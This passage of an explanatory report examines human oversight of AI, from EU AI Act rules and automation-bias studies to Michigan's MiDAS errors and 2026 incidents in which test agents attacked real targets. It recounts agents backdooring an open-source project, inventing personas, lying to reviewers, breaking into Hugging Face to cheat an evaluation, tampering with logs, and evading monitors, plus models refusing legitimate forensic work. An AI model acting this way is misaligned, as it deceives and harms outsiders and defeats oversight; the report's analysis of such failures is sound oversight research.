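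The 2026 changes also moved AI in machinery to separate safety rules, which must reflect Article 14's requirements by August 2028. The Act does not apply to military systems or to research and testing before a system reaches the market, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt. An AI agent that writes software for a company is usually not high-risk, so Article 14 does not cover it, or many of the other agents whose ability to find loopholes has improved most.

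### How well reviewers do

Laws like this are older than today's AI agents. In 2022 the policy researcher Ben Green published a survey of 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly could not provide the oversight the policies required, and that the policies gave agencies a false sense of security about faulty software. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites Green's work as a source for similar but less specific requirements in Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa.

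*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes evidence of automation bias from flight experiments in 1999. People followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and they cross-checked less when the automation was present.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more recent randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. This is discouraging for Article 14, because rejecting an output nearly always takes more work than approving it, and employers will tend to choose reviewers who are comfortable with AI.

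Giving reviewers more opportunity to investigate does not always help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants judged answers from an AI system they knew was usually but not always right. In the second of its two studies, they became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

These results may exaggerate how much automation bias affects professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, where workers gain by finishing quickly, and asked them unfamiliar questions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. The few studies that did find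 bias among such experts found a much weaker effect. So a radiologist reading a real patient's scan may well be a better check than the laboratory results imply, although radiologists can get tired or have too many scans to read.

### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, the unemployment agency in the US state of Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to identify people who had claimed benefits fraudulently and to set their penalties. The system decided many cases by itself and passed others to staff. The EU AI Act lists decisions about public benefits as high-risk, so Article 14 would probably cover a similar system in the EU today if it counted as AI.

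The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

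News reports often give a figure of 93%, as in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That figure came from an earlier, partial review, which reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). A reversal did not always mean that the agency owed the claimant money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat.

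We can't conclude from these figures that investigators halved the error rate. The agency did not assign cases to them at random, and its figures include only cases that ended in a penalty, so anyone whom an investigator cleared is missing. Suppose the cases sent to investigators had the same rate of false accusations as the others, 85 in every 100, and investigators never cleared a real fraudster. They would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 innocent people to bring the share of false findings down to 44%. But the share would also be 44% if MiDAS had referred a stronger set of cases, 44% of them false, and investigators had cleared nobody.

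Nearly 10,000 findings got past an investigator and were later reversed. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency's interim report on cases with some staff involvement, explains why. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight weeks. The average is $500 a week, so the person appears to have been working while claiming.

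An investigator who looked at the same average would have seen the same apparent fraud. The employer's weekly records would have shown whether there was fraud, but employers were often reluctant to supply them. The investigators and the software shared a blind spot, like the five reviewers in the earlier arithmetic. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency got new information by contacting the claimant.

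Automatic decisions continued for 22 months. Claimants sued in federal court, and a member of Congress, Sander Levin, pressed for a full review, which took until August 2017. By then the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million and had made trained staff responsible for every fraud finding. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) says the court settlement made this staffing change binding. The change was a weak fix by itself, because staff had already been involved in thousands of the bad findings. The US Department of Labor also disallowed wage averaging, which probably helped more because it removed the main source of error by both staff and software.

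### One bad request in a thousand

Michigan's agency made about 68,000 fraud findings in those 22 months, or roughly 145 per working day. Spending an hour on each would have taken about 20 full-time investigators. They would have found many mistakes, which tends to keep people alert, whereas someone who approves the actions of AI agents may go days without seeing a harmful one.

As an invented example, suppose a reviewer receives 60 requests an hour, one in 1,000 requests is harmful, and a proper check takes four minutes. If the reviewer checks 12 requests properly, 15 seconds remain for each of the other 48. A proper check catches 90% of harmful requests, and a 15-second glance catches 10%.

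If the reviewer picks the 12 at random, a harmful request has a one-in-five chance of a proper check. The chance of catching it is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%

The reviewer could instead let software pick the 12 most suspicious requests.

| How the reviewer chooses the 12 requests | Share of harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| At random | 26% |
| Software chooses, and its selection includes 80% of the harmful requests | 74% |
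| Software chooses, but the agent has learned to make harmful requests look ordinary | 10% |

Good software catches nearly three times as much as random selection, but software that the agent can predict does worse than random selection. A compromise would be to let the software choose six requests and pick the other six at random from the rest. This would catch about 19% against an agent that always evades the software.

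False alarms make the reviewer's job harder. A reviewer who wrongly stops 2% of harmless requests will make about 20 wrong stops per 1,000 requests. With random selection, the reviewer will make only 0.26 correct stops per 1,000, so a manager would see about 77 mistakes for every success and might well tell the reviewer to stop fewer requests. Narayanan and Kapoor expected constant approval to become a formality, and that could happen here even if everyone works diligently.

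### Can AI help the reviewers?

In breast-cancer screening, too, radiologists read many images and find few cancers. In Sweden's MASAI trial, which reported its main screening results in 2025, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. The software scored each scan for risk, sent most low-risk scans to a single radiologist and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary group, and had 44% less reading to do. The rate of false alarms was about the same.

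This is strong evidence that AI can improve human review, but it may not apply to reviewing an AI agent's work. An agent might change how its work looks in response to the software, which a tumour cannot do, and there may be no equivalent of the later examinations that show whether a radiologist was right.

AI assistance can also mislead experts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. In the same experiment, doctors with good AI support made better diagnoses than either doctors or the AI system alone. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, showing people arguments for both possible answers helped them when the AI system was wrong but gave no advantage overall.

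Review is hardest where nobody can quickly establish the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests models on one such task, judging proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals where one researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better, and asked models to predict which proposal that was.

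The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77% of the time. On 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance. No other model clearly beat chance, including Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released later.

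Some of the models' mistakes would matter for any kind of review. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to its preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. An agent that knew of these biases could tailor its work to them.

The researchers' 77% applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected for clear preferences. Before discussion, and without any selection for confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time on proposals written for the same question. According to a comment on *TASTE*, both people and Fable 5 might do better with more resources, since people spent only about ten minutes per proposal and Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% when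 it reasoned for longer. But the benchmark measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong about which proposals would turn out well.

Models do much better when they can measure success. Anthropic gave AI agents ten well-defined faults to reduce in other models, and the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This suggests introducing AI reviewers first in work that has a reliable test, such as checking whether a payroll program pays the right amounts, while people concentrate on whether the test measures the right thing. People would still have to guard against agents that exploit the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with METR's.

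### What a reviewer needs

Even a well-trained reviewer is unlikely to be an effective check with only 15 seconds per request. The simplest way to give reviewers more time is to send them fewer requests. A company could let an agent make easily reversible changes without approval, and require review only for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The company would then need to check how actions are sorted, because an agent might reach a harmful result through a series of small steps that each look reversible.

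Reviewers also need information from sources other than the system they are reviewing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the company's two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. A reviewer who read only the agent's summary might approve a job without learning that a file had been missing. Records that the agent cannot edit would help if the reviewer knows enough to interpret them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says reviewers are usually experts in the subject or people trained to detect AI failures.

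Independence would have helped in Michigan, where a phone call to a claimant could have revealed what the wage data didn't show. Independence also depends on how reviewers are paid. A reviewer whose bonus depends on how many requests they clear has a reason to approve doubtful ones, even with excellent information. Two reviewers are most useful if they form their opinions separately and from different evidence, but Article 14's two-person check requires only that they form them separately.

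Finally, a reviewer must have the authority to say no and have that decision followed, as the maintainer of a software project did when an AI agent submitted malicious code in a UK test in July 2026. An employee who expects to be disciplined for pressing a stop button has little authority. The button is also of little use if the agent finishes before the reviewer understands what is happening. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the oversight models it compares all assume a system that gives its output to a person. An agent may have already sent the email or moved the money by the time a person reviews its work, so a company that wants reviewers to have a real veto must make the agent wait for their approval.

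A company can test whether all this works. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for checking AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need direct evaluation. A company could slip known bad requests into the queue and count how many its reviewers stop. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by occasionally adding a fake image of a weapon to an X-ray scan. Planted requests also give reviewers something to find, which should keep them more alert when real bad requests are rare. The results would be most useful to a regulator if someone outside the company chose the planted requests, since the company could choose ones that are easy to spot.

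## The UK test in which an AI agent pressured a software maintainer

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models under voluntary agreements with developers, was running a cybersecurity exercise. During the exercise, one of the AI agents tried to get malicious code into a real, unrelated software project. It actively tried to deceive the people reviewing the code, who had not been warned that it was an AI. The attempt failed because a student examined the code and the project's maintainer refused it.

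### How open-source projects review code

Anyone can read, copy and improve open-source software. Many projects keep their code on the website GitHub, where an outsider can propose a change by submitting a pull request. A maintainer, who runs the project and is often unpaid, reviews the change and decides whether to accept it. Other users can comment publicly.

Many programs are built from open-source parts, so malicious code in one project can reach everyone who installs the next update. This is called a supply-chain attack. Code review is the main defence, but its quality varies widely. A small project may have a single person working in the evenings, rather than the dozens of experienced reviewers a famous project may have.

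### What the agents did

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs on seven models. In each run, an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI counted 19 actions, across ten runs, that agents took on the real internet and that went beyond the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
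| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions came from a single effort by a Mythos 5 agent. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that this effort lasted 34 hours. The agent had wrongly connected a real developer with the exercise. It submitted malicious code to the developer's project, disguised as an ordinary fix, and used invented identities to press for its approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent denied that anything was wrong and altered its earlier work to make it look harmless.

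The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the most that the models could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that internet access was standard in the institute's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. Staff had also misconfigured some runs, so the task appeared to have no solution within its limits. That probably pushed the agents towards more extreme methods, but it doesn't fully explain their behaviour, because some overstepped even with the correct instructions.

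Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or warned them not to. AISI explains that it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such a warning. The programmer Simon Willison was more surprised by AISI than by the agents. He wrote that attacks on real targets were entirely to be expected with open internet access and the filters off (Willison, 2026).

### The maintainer and the student

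In its August report, the institute credits a human maintainer with catching and refusing the malicious code. Maintainers are there to refuse bad code, so this check worked as designed. But the maintainer had help from a stranger, whose name became public only when Reuters found him.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, had applied for more than 20 internships that summer without success. He was looking for open-source projects to improve his GitHub record for employers, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which carries the Reuters story. He came across the pull request, noticed hidden malicious code in it and posted a warning. The agent's account replied that the code was harmless. A second account, which the agent had also created, then said that it had reviewed the code independently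 and found no problem.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Demir began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with help from Anthropic's Claude, and confirmed it. The maintainer closed the request. Demir told Reuters that he "actually thought it was a human."

A test of the code, not the better argument, persuaded Demir. This matters because AI can already out-argue expert debaters in text, and here it could also supply its own supporting witness. Testing the code in an isolated environment gave him evidence that the agent couldn't talk him out of, much as exhaust measurements did for the researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars. The isolation was also a necessary precaution. According to Willison's description of the institute's diagram of the incident, a suspicious outsider tested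 some of the agent's code, and the agent briefly gained access to that person's isolated environment.

Demir was there by luck, since no one had assigned him to check the project, and it probably had few other visitors. The institute's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), quotes Mythos 5 describing few downloads and no outside contributors. The maintainer might have spotted the code without Demir, but there is no way to know.

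### GitHub and the institute

GitHub's terms forbid this kind of deception. The company confirmed to the institute that some of the agents' actions had broken them, and it suspended the fake accounts. The terms are a designed check, but a weak one against an agent that can open another account. When GitHub suspended an account in another part of the test, the agent appealed. In the earlier calculation of layered checks, a suspension like this counts as a failed attempt, after which the agent can try again.

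GitHub's defences helped indirectly. The agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get round some of the site's restrictions. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the pull request.

The agent got past one check but set off an alarm, which is how defenders hope layered checks will work. However, the alarm came from general monitoring of AISI's systems, which was not designed to catch an agent deceiving strangers. An agent that had found a less conspicuous route might have continued until somebody read the records. AISI acknowledges that monitoring built for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

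| Stage | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|
| First unsanctioned actions (25 July) | – |
| Security alert (28 July) | about 3 days |
| All runs stopped | within 1 hour |
| Public disclosure (4 August) | 1 week |
| Follow-up studies (23 October) | 11 weeks |

The shutdown was a designed response, and it worked well partly because the agents were running on the institute's own machines. The institute then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, and contacted the people affected. It has found no resulting real-world harm. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it has also scanned about 40,000 records of past tests.

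This was all much faster than the exposure of Volkswagen. But the student and the institute did not know of each other's work. Demir was arguing with the agent while it was still running, and he had no idea who else to tell besides the maintainer. AISI judged that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow", and that the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than the reliable technical barrier it would have preferred.

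### What happened when researchers replayed the scenario

In August the institute could not say how far the agent had understood that its targets were real. At one point, in reasoning quoted by iTnews, the agent reasoned that it was more likely that GitHub was "genuinely real", but it kept treating the developers as part of the exercise. An honest mistake would be much less worrying than indifference, because better information could correct a mistake.

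Järviniemi and colleagues tested this with the summaries that agents write during long tasks to keep track of their work. They took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the internet was real. In some replays, the model continued the task while another program imitated the internet so that nobody could be harmed. In others, the researchers asked the model about the situation.

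After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 replays.

The researchers reasonably emphasise the three attacks that the instruction failed to stop, since an employee who ignored such an instruction 12% of the time would not keep the job. But the instruction stopped the other 22 of the 25 attacks, while 16 facts about the victim had stopped none. This suggests that the July agents might have behaved much better if one clear sentence had told them to leave outsiders alone. It also suggests that the model responded far more to an explicit rule than to the reason for having one, so there is little basis for relying on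 it where nobody has written a rule.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's behaviour as "motivated reasoning". When they asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, although many ordinary programmers use one. Another was that the exercise must have a solution, so this route must be the intended one. All the clearly invalid arguments favoured continuing. The researchers suspect that training rewards models for reaching conclusions that let them finish the task, but they had no access to training details and describe their evidence as indirect.

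Anthropic ran its own replays of the test from a particular point in the record. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, describes Anthropic's findings as severe overreach and dishonesty.

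According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. That may be true of this incident, which involved fake accounts and openly malicious code. But Järviniemi and colleagues point to one of Anthropic's own incidents, in which a monitor that checks records afterwards would probably have missed the misconduct because the model had explained it away in its reasoning.

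### How newer models compared

The replays started in the middle of an attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to test whether models would start one themselves. Each challenge had a defined target and a history of failed attempts. They ran each challenge several times on most models and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

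| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
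| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. Cohen and his colleagues described this problem in 2024.

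OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. This is also hard to interpret, because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. A model that correctly concludes that nobody can be hurt may behave differently with real people. But models also make this claim during real work. OpenAI found it in 0.76% of its internal traffic, and Mythos 5 made it about a real maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says the situation is simulated.

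The last column of the table may matter as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, mostly because it saw practical obstacles, and a more capable model would face fewer of them. In the replays, where the attack was already under way, GPT-5.5 often continued it.

### Did human vigilance hold?

The July test gives good reason to trust existing checks. The agent had open internet access, no filters and more than a day to work on its targets. A hobbyist and a student who thought they were dealing with a person still stopped it, using ordinary precautions that programmers had adopted because of human attackers. The public cannot buy these models in the configuration the institute tested. The institute's alarm also did not depend on Demir or the maintainer, so one mistake would not have disabled every check.

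But the sample is very small. Even if all ten runs were separate and equally serious attempts, each with a 26% chance of succeeding, all ten would still fail about one time in 20. So ten failures can't rule out a success rate that would be intolerable if such agents were common. The attempts also weren't fully separate, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

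The agent also made mistakes that a more capable one might avoid. It had chosen the wrong target, so even a successful attack on the maintainer would not have solved its challenge. It hid its code so badly that a student could find it, then drew attention to itself by arguing. A more capable agent could submit useful repairs for months before it tried anything harmful, and a tired volunteer would have good reason to trust it. Human attackers have done this, but an agent could do it on many projects at once.

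For these reasons, the July result is better evidence about the agents of mid-2026 than about their successors. It is also little evidence about projects that someone like Demir doesn't happen to visit. The other laboratories' incidents that summer, including the intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face, make it harder to treat this one as a freak event.

The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding monitoring that can block an agent while it runs, and checks that every task can be solved as intended. These changes are sensible and don't depend on the agent behaving well. They protect outsiders from the institute's own tests, but they don't help a maintainer who receives a pull request from someone else's agent.

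The follow-up experiments used an imitation internet, which put nobody at risk but which the models could recognise as fake. GPT-6 Astra recognised it so often that the researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the replays. The July test produced clearer evidence of how an agent treats people, partly because the people were real, but no responsible tester can repeat it.

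## The Hugging Face intrusion: who noticed, and when

Two weeks before the UK test, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity evaluation reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently trying to get the evaluation's answers. Hugging Face noticed first. OpenAI didn't realise its own models were responsible until nine days after the break-in.

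The models were trying to cheat on a test that was itself a safety measure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company runs such evaluations to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it needs before release. Volkswagen cheated to make its cars look cleaner than they were, whereas the OpenAI agents sought a high score on a test of hacking ability, which would have made them look more dangerous and given OpenAI more reason to restrict them.

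To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, as the UK institute later did. The two main checks left were the isolation of the test machines and the monitoring of OpenAI's own network.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to act earlier, according to its technical report on the incident. On 26 May, agents in other test and training runs got internet access that OpenAI had not intended them to have. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents.

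On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking evaluation that later led to the Hugging Face attack, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' activity crashed a shared service that supplied software to the test machines. Responders looked into the crash on 5 July and found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the service.

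This time OpenAI intervened by taking the service offline, revoking the agents' credentials and rebuilding the service. The new version came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and cybersecurity tests resumed the next day. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, just under 47 hours after the new version came online. No cybersecurity tests were running for part of that time.

People received warnings from the monitoring but misjudged them, partly because the warnings went to different teams. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage were not aware of the agents' message board or its significance, although another team had seen such messages in May. Alerts are also harder to interpret when the agents' assigned task is to attack computers, because a network scan that would alarm a bank's security staff can look like ordinary work in a hacking test. This difficulty partly excuses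 the decision of 27 June. It is a weaker excuse for restarting the tests on 7 July, after someone had seized control of a service outside the exercise.

### Ten days from entry to public statement

| Date in July 2026 | Event | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Start of the activity that Hugging Face later reconstructed | – |
| 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 |
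| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 |
| 19 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert | 8 |
| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and they make the connection | 9 |
| 21 | OpenAI makes a public statement | 10 |

Accounts of the attack give two different lengths. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. That period of about four and a half days includes preparations on other companies' services. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face. The shorter period is the fairer test of Hugging Face's monitoring, which could hardly have caught the agents before they arrived. OpenAI's monitoring had more time, since eleven and a half days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert of 19 July.

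On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally exposed the agents came from OpenAI's internal systems and had no obvious link to Hugging Face. After 13 July, agents had gone back to attacking those systems, and the monitoring tool detected unusual use of credentials there at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own systems, but they continued elsewhere until OpenAI, which alone could switch them off, did so.

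The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Either company might eventually have worked it out alone. Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the FBI by the time OpenAI called, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*.

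The eight days between entry and OpenAI's alert were much shorter than the seven years it took to expose Volkswagen, but these agents worked far faster than Volkswagen's engineers. They averaged about 160 recorded actions an hour, which would allow more than 30,000 in eight days. Most of the 17,600 recorded actions failed, and the agents then tried something else. A regulator that uses detection delay to measure containment should therefore compare the delay with how much the system can do in that time.

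OpenAI's later repairs address much of what went wrong. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every run involving the family of models behind the attack, though it found one more version still in use on 29 July. It is writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and who can pause a test. It also ran the review software from its products on records of the attack, and found that the software would have flagged many of the agents' actions. OpenAI could probably have used the software to alert staff without spoiling its measurement of the models' full ability, as blocking the actions would have done.

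### How Hugging Face caught the agents

According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. This supports Hanson's argument that defenders will have AI too.

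The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to process the attack records, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. A small hospital, unlike an AI company, probably couldn't make that change during an emergency.

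Even Hugging Face seems to have lost time over the weekend. The agents got in on a Saturday, and the company wrote on the following Thursday that it had detected them "earlier this week". It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

The damage was limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests. But the agents had obtained much wider access, including the equivalent of administrator control over one group of servers. Hugging Face's response kept them from going further. The agents were also looking for something narrow, which probably limited the harm at least as much, and a defender can't count on that.

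### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's statement prompted other developers to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of the company's own cybersecurity tests that began on 23 July. By the next day, Anthropic had found three intrusions among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. It notified its testing contractor and the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

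That first internal search missed some transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR's outside investigation, which had not yet begun, Anthropic identified a further set of runs with internet access and found a fourth intrusion among them, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

| Incident | Who found it | Delay before the developer knew | Had the victims noticed? | Time from knowing to publishing |
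|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days | Yes | 1 day |
| Anthropic, first three | Anthropic | Up to nearly 4 months | No, in the two cases known | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth | Anthropic | About 7 months | Unclear | Under 6 weeks |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google | The testing contractor | 2 to 3 months | Unclear | About 7 weeks |

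Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. It told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective. Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta to ask when it had detected the breach and when it had told those affected. The office also called for federal rules on testing and disclosure.

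Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a security test in May. *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (News, 2026) reports that a contractor told Google at the end of July. Google made nothing public until the Wall Street Journal asked about it in September. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI labs without a disclosed security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Anyone comparing the companies' public records in August could have wrongly concluded that Google's tests were better contained.

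The same contractor, Irregular, ran the tests in all the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. Willison (2026), who logs such incidents, records that an OpenAI model also attacked a real website during one of Irregular's tests. Each time, the developer thought the test was sealed off, but a setup mistake had left the internet connection open. Although the four developers compete with each other, their checks were not fully separate here because they shared a blind spot, like the five reviewers who all relied on one incomplete report.

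The attack on Hugging Face was also much easier to notice than most of the others, because hundreds of agents took part in it. In Anthropic's cases, a single copy of a model worked alone, sometimes exploiting just a weak password, and the intrusions stayed hidden for months. Measured detection delays therefore make oversight look better than it is, because they leave out breaches that nobody has found.

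One automatic check did work quickly. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had installed and run it. The removal didn't reveal where the software had come from, which Anthropic discovered only by reading its own records.

### What Anthropic concluded about its models

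In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. Its instructions had told the models that they had no internet access, and the models appeared to believe that the real companies were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic largely withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and that the models were reckless about possible harm. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model said.

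The most serious case was the PyPI upload by Mythos 5, which also pressured the maintainer in the UK test. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the task. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most replays, so Anthropic thinks it may have stopped by luck.

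Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in these four incidents, and that the company found no attempts to evade oversight. This is reassuring, because investigators could still find out months later what the models had done, but it doesn't show that the models were candid. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. In the UK test, which Anthropic's assessment did not cover, the same model publicly denied what it was doing.

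OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the records of their work to hide their cheating from the automatic grader. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use, so the evidence was intact when somebody finally read it. It also says it found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the three intrusions it had found in July. Its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behaviour. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, caught two of the three. It missed the Mythos 5 case, where the model had explained away its conduct.

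### Who decides what the public learns

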